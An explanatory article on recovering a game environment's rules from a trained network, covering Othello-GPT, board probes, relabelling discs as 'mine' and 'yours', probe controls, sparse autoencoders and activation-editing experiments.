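# Recovering an Environment's Rules from an Agent's Learned Model

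## What an environment's rules are and where an agent might hold them

Recovering an environment's rules from an agent's learned model means working out how a game or simulated world behaves by examining a neural network that has learned to act in it or predict it. The work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks compute internally. The network's training may not have included a statement of the rules, but a network that reliably picks legal moves must contain something that serves the function of at least some of them. Researchers try to find that something, test it and write it down, because a trained network may hold knowledge of its environment that nobody has put into words. People usually benefit from such knowledge by deploying the network and trusting its choices, whereas a readable set of rules would let them learn from the network without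 deploying it.

### The five parts of a set of rules

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and can move one square up, down, left or right, as long as it stays on the grid. Reaching the charger in the top-right corner earns one point and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move earns nothing. This is a complete set of environment rules, with five parts: the starting state, the legal actions, the transition function (which square the robot lands on), the reward and the ending. A planner needs all five. Without the ending, for example, the highest-scoring plan would be to step on and off the charger forever, earning a point every second move.

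Such an environment is usually formalised as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. On the grid, every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1; a slippery floor might give the agent a 0.9 probability of moving to the neighbouring square and a 0.1 probability of staying put. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the charger (four moves) is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a six-move detour about 0.59. The discount is part of the agent's objective rather than the grid's behaviour, so it is not one of the five parts of the environment's rules.

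"Markov" refers to a condition on what counts as a state. As Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the future may depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier:

P(next state, reward | whole history) = P(next state, reward | current state, current action)

If a locked door blocks the charger and the key is in the top-left corner, the robot's square is no longer enough to define the state. Two robots on the same square can have different futures if only one has the key, so the state must also record whether the robot has it.

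People who write rules for machines use much the same five-way split. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) sets out the Game Description Language, which has keywords for the starting position, legal moves, next position, payoff and ending, and adds two more to cover dice and hidden cards. A program can play an unfamiliar game from such a description alone. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a large language model writes the rules as Python functions that list the legal moves, step the game forward, and report whether the game is over and each player's payoff. An ordinary search program then plays by calling these functions. This method beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model, in nine of ten games. Text or code of this sort is a rule description, meaning that someone can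 apply it without the network.

### Two kinds of agent

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, planned its moves by searching ahead with a perfect simulator of the game. The simulator supplied the position that follows each move, the moves available there, and whether the game had ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which replaces the simulator inside the search with learned networks. These encode the observed position as a vector (the latent state), update that vector for each candidate move, and use it to predict rewards, likely outcomes and promising moves. The search runs entirely on these vectors. Training makes the predictions more accurate but never compares a latent state with the real position, so the agent is free to "invent, internally, the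 rules or dynamics" that make for good planning. The dynamics network, which updates the latent state, is therefore an obvious place to look for a transition function, but nothing guarantees that what it has learned resembles the rules of chess.

A sequence model trained on lists of moves is barely an agent, since it has no goal and does no search. Given the moves so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next move, and training adjusts it until those probabilities fit the games in the data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-studied case, Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello. No part of such a model is designed to represent a board or a rule. If the model does contain the rules, they arose because they helped with prediction, and they could be anywhere in it.

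Researchers use the term "world model" for two different things, which causes some confusion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) distinguishes them: an internal representation of what is going on, and a mechanism that simulates what could happen next. MuZero has the second by design, but finding out whether Othello-GPT has the first requires experiments.

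Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it processes a list of tokens, which here are moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer does this. The network first turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier positions in the list to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes on each position separately. Both read from the vector at a position and add their results back to it. The residual stream is the running total of the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the network converts this total into a score for every possible next move.

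The network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, differ from game to game, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. So if the network represents the current board, the board is in the activations and the rules have to be in the weights, since the weights determine how each new move changes the activations. Reading either takes more than looking up a single number. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the network's behavior. So there is no reason to expect the 37th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. A fact about the board may correspond to a particular combination of hundreds of numbers, which someone has to search for.

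### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello has short rules but an awkward state. Two players, Black and White, share an eight-by-eight board and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns run from a to h, left to right, and rows run from 1 to 8, top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5, and Black moves first.

A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that it flanks opposing discs, meaning that an unbroken straight line of one or more of them lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line may be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and one disc can flank lines in several directions at once, according to the manual for the version of the game made by KDE, a free-software community. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to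 flip every flanked disc, even when this is a disadvantage. Other discs that become sandwiched as a result of a flip are not flipped. Players must pass when they cannot flank any discs, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, even if some squares are still empty, and the player with more discs wins.

In the Federation's sample game, Black first plays c4. The white disc on d4 is now between black discs on c4 and e4 in row 4, so it flips. Black then holds c4, d4, e4 and d5, and White holds only e5. White can answer only at c3 (flanking d4 on the diagonal), e3 (flanking e4) or c5 (flanking d5).

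*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts violations into three classes, which the same position illustrates. White at d4 would break the empty-square rule. White at a1 would land on an empty square but flank nothing. White at f5 would be out of turn, meaning that the move is currently legal for Black but not for White. The full state therefore includes who is to move as well as the board, because passing means that turns do not strictly alternate.

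The table shows how the grid and Othello fill the same five slots. Its last two columns give the matching keyword in the Game Description Language and the matching function in the Python interface that *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses for games of this kind.

| Part of the rules | Robot on the grid | Othello | Keyword | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot in the bottom-left corner | Four central discs, Black to move | init | initial_state |
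| Legal actions | Moves that stay on the grid | Empty squares that flank a line | legal | legal_actions |
| Transition | Robot moves one square | New disc, flips, change of turn | next | apply_action |
| Reward | One point at the charger | Win for the larger number of discs | goal | returns |
| Ending | Robot reaches the charger | Neither player can move | terminal | is_terminal |

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT none of this. The network has 8 layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill (the four central squares start out occupied), and a game is simply a list of those tokens. The network never received a picture of a board, the information that c4 is next to d4, or a note of whose disc went where. There is no token for a pass either, so if the network keeps track of whose turn it is,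 it has to work out the passes for itself. (Li and colleagues label the rows with letters and start from the mirror image of the official position, so squares in their paper do not match the ones above.)

The training set was 20 million synthetic games. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a program generated them by choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves at each turn. Random players have no strategy to imitate, so legality is almost the only thing worth learning, and the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves and gives the rest none.

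The network did learn it. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the network was relying on memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. On the ordinary test games, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. The network can therefore handle move sequences that it cannot have memorised, but this result doesn't show whether it uses anything like a board and a flipping rule.

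Games suit this kind of research because their rules are already known. A few lines of code can compute the true Othello board after any list of moves, so researchers have unlimited labelled examples and can check any rule they claim to have found in the network. They couldn't do this with a network trained on, say, a poorly understood biological system, which is where recovered rules would be worth having. Success on Othello only tests the methods, since it teaches nobody anything about the game.

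### Three achievements that are easy to confuse

Even with an answer key, "recovering the rules" can mean quite different things.

The most modest is an accurate probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations, for example whether d4 is black, white or empty, and it is accurate if its predictions match the real board. Nanda describes how this can go wrong. If the probe is itself a large, powerful network, it could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. Its accuracy might be perfect even though Othello-GPT stored only the moves. A simpler probe can also mislead if it detects a by-product that the network computes but never uses. A probe that avoids both problems still recovers only states, such as the positions before and after a move, and not the rule that connects them.

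A faithful description of a network matches what it computes, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 recorded championship games, which were far fewer than the synthetic games and full of strategy. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, so a faithful description of that network would include rules that permit illegal moves. The description would help someone predict the network's next move but mislead someone trying to learn Othello.

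The third achievement is a description that is both correct and usable. It is correct if it matches the real environment, and usable if a person or program can predict or plan with it in situations that weren't used to write it. The Federation's rulebook is both, but it wasn't derived from Othello-GPT or any other network. This matters in practice because a researcher who already knows the rules of Othello can write them down, check them against real games, get a perfect score and credit the network with knowledge that came from the researcher. Only a test of faithfulness would catch this mistake.

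Correctness is harder to establish than a good test score suggests. Aguilar Martín had a language model write the code for a small board game from a rules text that left out one rule, a tiebreak that awards the game on material when play reaches a move limit. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players and about half of those between competent ones. When no game in the random sample triggered it, the code predicted every transition in the sample correctly, and it was right on more than 98% of the states that a planner visited while using it. But in 4,800 games, an agent built to have the same gap scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match, and the language model's own code did at least as badly. The study did not look inside a game-playing network, but the same problem applies to rules recovered from one.

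## Reading the board from a model trained only on moves

Researchers use probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's residual stream, and the best probes get more than 99% of squares right. But the first attempt with the simplest kind of probe failed, and the reason matters for reading the state of an environment that people don't yet understand.

### How to train a probe

Training a board probe takes five steps:

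1. Run a large number of games through the trained network, without changing its weights, and save the activations after every move.
2. Replay the same games in an ordinary Othello program and write down what is on each of the 64 squares after every move. These are the labels.
3. Choose a layer. The residual stream has a different value after each of the eight layers, so researchers often train one probe per layer and compare them.
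4. Fit the probe, so that it predicts the labels from the activations.
5. Test it on games that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest probe is linear. Call the saved vector of 512 activations h. For each square s, the probe has a grid of weights W_s with three rows (one for each possible content of the square) and 512 columns. Its prediction is

P(content of square s) = softmax(W_s h)

Each row produces one score, a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and the softmax function turns each square's three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights to raise the probability it gives to the square's true content. With 64 squares and three rows per square, the probe has 192 rows and 98,304 weights. A linear probe can only add activations up with fixed weights, so it can't multiply one activation by another.

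Two positions one move apart have almost the same board, so if one is in a probe's training set and the other is in its test set, the test is easier than it looks. Li and colleagues split individual examples at random, while Cao and colleagues, who took 58 positions from each of 20,000 games, kept all the positions from a game on the same side of the split. The random split doesn't seem to have mattered much in Othello, because probes also score above 99% when the split is by game.

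In the collection of randomly generated games that Cao and colleagues used, one of the four opening moves starts only 10.78% of the games, though by symmetry each should start a quarter. The file is in alphabetical order and stops at 45 megabytes, which cuts that opening short. A probe could therefore do worse on some squares for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

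Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right 53% of the time. Their linear probes beat that, but not by much more than they did on a network that had learned nothing: at the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, against 26.7% on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. (A random network still passes on some information about which moves came up, so a probe can beat 53% on it.)

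They then tried a slightly more powerful probe, a small network with two layers of its own:

P(content of square s) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h))

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe compute more than weighted sums. The probe's error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer of Othello-GPT but stayed above 25% on the random network. Chance can't explain the difference, since the error rates had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points across 100 runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

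In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%, higher than the non-linear probe's accuracy with the old labels.

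In hindsight the new labels are natural, because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A network that predicts moves for Black and White in turn can use one procedure for both if it stores the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

Linear probes fail on the old colour labels because recovering a disc's colour requires combining two facts, whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. After Black opens at c4, the disc on d4 is black and White is to move, so d4 is "yours". If White replies at e3, d4 stays black but becomes "mine". A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. If each fact is coded as +1 or −1, the colour is their product. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour, though a two-layer probe can.

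This would also explain why the linear probes reached only 75% to 80% accuracy. Suppose a probe can tell which squares are empty but has to guess the colour of every disc. It would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 47%, or 76.5% in all.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy per square | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "empty" | Black, white, empty | 53% | Li and colleagues |
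| Most common content of that square at that move number | Not stated | 61.8% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Linear probe, random network | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Non-linear probe, random network | Black, white, empty | 74.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear probe, Othello-GPT | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Non-linear probe, Othello-GPT | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | Li and colleagues |
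| Linear probe, Othello-GPT | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |

Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable to look for. A non-linear probe can hide that mistake by converting the network's variable into the researcher's. So when a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, that is a good reason to try other labels before deciding that the representation is complicated. In Othello there were only two obvious ways to describe a disc, and researchers did not find the better one until a second paper.

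The new labels can also be wrong when a player passes. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" by counting moves, with Black to play on odd moves and White on even ones. After a pass, the same player moves twice in a row, and from then on this count would give every disc the wrong owner. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by replaying each game and recording whose turn it really is.

Relabelling also made it easier to see how the network builds up its representation of the board. Accuracy rises steadily from 90.9% after the first layer to 99.6% after the seventh. Nanda and colleagues could tell whether a square was empty much sooner, with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, as soon as attention had passed along the list of earlier moves. This makes sense because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when no one has played there yet. They also trained a linear probe to predict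 which discs the latest move had flipped. It reached an F1 score of 0.97, where F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.

### Other networks and another game

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and found nearly the same thing. After the last of eight layers, a linear probe scored 74.9% when squares were labelled by colour and 99.5% when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". They also trained a single-layer network, which made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, but their interventions suggest that a network this small doesn't use its representation of the board to choose moves.

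*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) is a replication that covers more architectures but provides weaker evidence about the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs and sizes, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so learning to play legally doesn't depend on one particular design.

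Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than training a probe for each square. They measured how well the results lined up and got similarities between 69% and 97%. The models therefore have something in common, but it might be the move number or the last few moves rather than the board. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their predictions on synthetic games were still illegal. The "99% accuracy" in the abstract isn't the accuracy of a board probe and shouldn't be compared with the probe accuracies above.

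Chess is a harder test, with six kinds of piece on each side. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used a chess model that Karvonen had trained earlier. The model has the same architecture as Othello-GPT but learned from the written moves of 16 million games between people on Lichess. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes for each of the twelve piece types on each of the 64 squares reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for Othello.

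The chess model also seems to represent the board relative to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by saving activations only right before White's moves, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

### A probe with the structure of a board

A linear probe treats its 192 rows as unrelated. Nothing in it reflects the fact that "d4 is mine" and "d4 is empty" concern the same square, or that "d4 is mine" and "e4 is mine" concern the same owner. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that does share these parts. It learns one vector r_s for each square, one vector f_c for each of the three contents, and a linear map M that turns the activations into a matrix. The score for content c on square s is

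score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(h) f_c

In their main version, each square has a vector of 52 numbers and each content a vector of two. Two numbers are enough because the contents differ only in whether the square is occupied and whose disc is on it. The whole probe has 56,582 weights, a little over half as many as the linear probe, and gets 99% of squares right. When Cao and colleagues compared the two probes on the same data, the tensor product probe scored 99.20% and the linear one 99.37%.

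To test whether any compression method would have worked, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique that keeps only the most important directions. At the same number of weights, accuracy fell to 85%, so the saving seems to come from separating squares from contents.

The learned square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to squares that touch it. The probe's training data could have produced some of this pattern, since neighbouring squares tend to fill up together. To find out how much, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations, made by giving every combination of square and content a random vector and adding up the 64 that applied to each real board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained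 24% of the variation in how similar their vectors were on these activations, compared with 54% for Othello-GPT. The probe also reached 99% accuracy on the artificial activations, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and contents separately. If each square's vector has 64 numbers instead of 52, the new probe is the linear probe written another way. To use the new probe, the researcher must also know beforehand that the state consists of squares with contents.

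### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

A probe with tens of thousands of weights and a million training examples can learn a lot by itself, so its accuracy might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be tag 17. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

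A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The non-linear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was therefore only 4.5 points, against 26 for the linear one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

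Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Applying this control directly to Othello would probably not work well. The equivalent would be to give each move a random label for each square, such as "whenever the latest move is c4, call d4 white". But Othello has only 60 possible moves, and a linear probe with 512 inputs could easily memorise a label for each, so even a good probe might have low selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a related objection to the original method. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real English it can be either. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation,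 which makes it a poor imitation of the real task.

Another proposal, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to score a probe by how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or complicated weights then gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

Memorisation is not much of a worry in Othello, because games between random players soon diverge and a probe can't do well on new games by remembering old ones. But a probe might still compute the board from a stored list of moves, as Nanda worried. The random network is a good check on this, because its activations also carry information about the moves, and the non-linear probe still got a quarter of squares wrong on it. The check isn't perfect, since a trained network might store the moves more neatly and make the probe's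 task easier. The success of linear probes is more reassuring, because they only add up activations, which is not enough to work out a chain of flips from a plain list of moves.

Move number also needs a control, because most squares are full late in a game. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models by shuffling the true labels among examples from the same position in the sequence. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only the position. In Othello, this would mean swapping boards between games at the same move number, and the probe should score about 62%, the figure in the table for guessing from the move number.

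Baselines need checking too. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network scores only 34–37%, but a probe could score 53% by always answering "empty". Li and colleagues' baseline of 73% is more believable, whatever produced the lower figure.

### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99% per square sounds close to perfect, but a board has 64 squares. If errors on different squares are independent, the chance of getting the whole board right is

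0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

If errors on different squares are independent, nearly half of the boards would contain at least one mistake at 99% accuracy per square. At 99.6%, the best figure from Nanda and colleagues, about 77% of boards would be right, and reaching 94% takes 99.9% per square. Recovering the transition function is harder because it requires a correct board both before and after a move. At 99% per square, both boards would be right only 28% of the time, assuming their errors are also independent of each other.

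Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A probe that misses a flip, for example, may get several discs in the same line wrong at once. At 99% accuracy per square, a board has 0.64 errors on average. If every board with errors had exactly four, 16% of boards would have errors and 84% would be fully correct. The share of fully correct boards could be as low as 36%, if no board had more than one error, or as high as 99%, if a few boards were entirely wrong. Because per-square accuracy doesn't determine whole-board accuracy, researchers should report both.

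The average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. Empty squares are easy and make up more than half of the data. If every error fell on an occupied square, 99% accuracy overall would mean about 98% on occupied squares. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, and that in more and more positions no layer gives a completely correct board. They could not tell whether these boards are hard for the network to compute or unnecessary, since there may be simpler ways to find a legal move late in the game.

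### Finding features without labels

All of these probes need labels, so the researcher has to know what the state consists of before looking for it. This is possible for Othello, but not for an environment whose state variables are unknown.

Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, …, often 8,192 of them for a 512-number residual stream, and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few:

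h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction is a feature, b is a constant vector, and the numbers f₁, f₂, … measure how active each feature is. They are never negative, and most of them should be zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Training uses no labels for squares or discs. The hope is that the features will match the facts that the network represents.

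In board games, researchers can check a model's features against the actual board. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an early attempt to find single features in an Othello network that reliably indicated when a particular square had a particular content. It found such features for only 33 of the 192 combinations of square and content.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of the two games and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. To measure coverage, they found the single feature that best predicts each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find which facts each feature predicts with at least 95% precision. They then rebuilt the boards of another 1,000 games by combining the facts linked to the active features.

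| Method (best scores) | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The trained network's features therefore encode most of the board, but not with one feature for each fact about it. For example, a feature might be active only when a particular group of discs is present. It would then predict each of those discs with high precision but miss the boards where they appear separately. Enough features of this kind can together reconstruct a board, even though none is a good detector for a single square.

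The coverage figure for Othello may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring code, noticed that it leaves out empty squares but divides by all 192 combinations, so the score can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If this applies to the 0.52 in the table, the average over the combinations that are scored is about 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 exceeds that maximum, so it must have been calculated differently, and the gap between the two methods is probably smaller than it looks.

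Newer designs haven't raised coverage much. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of sparse autoencoder, each adjusted to have roughly 220 active features at a time. The highest coverage was still near 0.5 on the uncorrected scale, and reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 depending on the type.

Othello may be an unusually bad fit for sparse autoencoders. Every square always has some content, so a dictionary with one feature for each combination of square and content would need 64 active features at every position, and the training penalty discourages having that many. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in an Othello network with only 128 dimensions, the number of active features sometimes approached 128. For a language model layer with 512 dimensions, 10 to 20 is typical. Low coverage in Othello is therefore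 weak evidence about how sparse autoencoders would do in an environment where only a few things are true at once.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether matching the probes is the right goal. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders give a more robust view of what Othello-GPT has learned, because linear probes mainly pick up whatever is useful for classification. Sparse autoencoders can also find features that go beyond the contents of individual squares. In the chess model, Karvonen and colleagues found one feature that is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, and another for moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin.

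But the researchers could recognise these features because they know chess, and their reconstruction method needs the true boards to work out what each feature means. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, but labels are needed to name its features. If an environment's state is unknown, a researcher would have to look through the situations that activate each of several thousand features and guess what those situations have in common.

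## Testing whether the model uses the board that was read out

A probe can show that the board is in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. To test that, researchers edit the board in the activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match. In Othello-GPT they do, with very few errors. But a large 2026 study of chess models concluded that the boards its probes read had little relation to the moves the models predicted. The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the chess study read the board at the very end of the network and never edited it.

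### How a board can be readable but unused

Each layer reads the residual stream through its own weights, which respond to some combinations of activations and ignore others. Training a probe fits separate weights to any combination that predicts the board, whether or not a later layer responds to that combination. A probe can also read a board that the network has finished using to work out its moves, because layers only add to the stream and the board stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

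Hazineh and colleagues found that changing the board in the middle layers of their eight-layer Othello network affected its moves, but changing it in the last two layers did not, although the board was still readable there.

A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the fact it is meant to predict. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained an Othello network on games between artificial players who favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on a network trained on ordinary random games reached 93%, even though that training gave the network no need to represent such preferences, because discs pile up near the favoured corner. When Baldwin edited the activations along the first probe's direction, the top move sometimes changed, but the preference never fully reversed.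 Stronger edits made all moves, legal or illegal, about equally likely.

### Editing one disc

An intervention on the board takes four steps:

1. Run a game through the network and record the probability of each next move.
2. Pick a square and a new content for it, then use an ordinary Othello program to list the legal moves on the edited board.
3. Run the game again, but change the activations at the latest move so that the probe reads the edited board.
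4. Compare the new predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

With a linear probe, step 3 is a single addition. If h is the residual stream and w is the probe's row of 512 weights for "d4 is mine", the edited stream is

h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α sets the strength of the edit. This raises the probe's score for "d4 is mine" by α‖w‖.

Take the position after Black opens at c4, where White's only disc is on e5 and d4 is "yours". Changing d4 to "mine" puts a white disc there, which changes White's legal moves as follows:

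| White's move | Real board | Edited board | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | Legal | Illegal | It flanked d4, which is no longer black |
| c5 | Legal | Legal | Flanks d5, with e5 at the other end |
| e3 | Legal | Legal | Flanks e4, with e5 at the other end |
| b4 | Illegal | Legal | Flanks c4, with d4 at the other end |
| d6 | Illegal | Legal | Flanks d5, with d4 at the other end |
| f4 | Illegal | Legal | Flanks e4, with d4 at the other end |

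Before the edit, an ideal network gives c3, c5 and e3 a probability of one third each. If it uses the board, the edit should reduce the probability of c3 to almost zero and give the five moves that are legal on the edited board about a fifth each.

The edited position never occurs in a real game, so the network can't have memorised this answer. Black's first move always flips a disc, leaving four black discs and one white, but the edited board has three black and two white. The d4 direction also can't work by promoting a fixed list of moves. The edit makes b4 legal only because c4 is black, and f4 only because e4 is black. In another position, the same change to d4 would allow different moves, so the network has to combine the edited square with the rest of the board to get the legal moves right.

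### Results in Othello

Li and colleagues had a non-linear probe, so they couldn't add a fixed direction. Instead, they used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the activations in whatever direction most increases the probe's confidence in the edited board. They edited the activations at the latest move in every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction at every layer.

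Both teams scored edits the same way. They took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board (five in the example), and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. If the top five contained c3 instead of f4, that would count as two errors. For the baseline, they compared the network's original predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

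| Edit | Study | Average errors | Average errors with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable positions | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a disc, unreachable positions | Li and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's owner | Nanda and colleagues | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 0.11 | 1.99 |

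Errors come in pairs under this scoring, since every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per edit therefore means at most 6% of edits led to any mistake.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares matter for a particular move. They edited each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which would be expected if it had learned strategy as well as legality.

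These edits show that the board can control the predictions, but not that the network always depends on it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which a probe reads the whole board correctly, and the earliest at which the network's most probable moves are exactly the legal ones. From around the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly so towards the end. The network may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board still works in these positions, as the last row of the table shows, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

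*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical analysis, argues partly from the edits that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. The edits show that the network's predictions depend on a board, but not whether it applies one general flanking rule to that board or many special cases.

### Limits of editing with a probe

An edit can change more than the researcher intends. If v is the probe's row for some other fact about the board, the edit changes that fact's score by α(v·w)/‖w‖, which is zero only if v and w are at right angles. When Baldwin changed the corner disc at a1, the disc at b2 changed as well, and the network gave a low probability to a move that was legal on the board Baldwin had meant to create. Its predictions fitted the board it now represented. Such side effects add up when an edit changes many squares.

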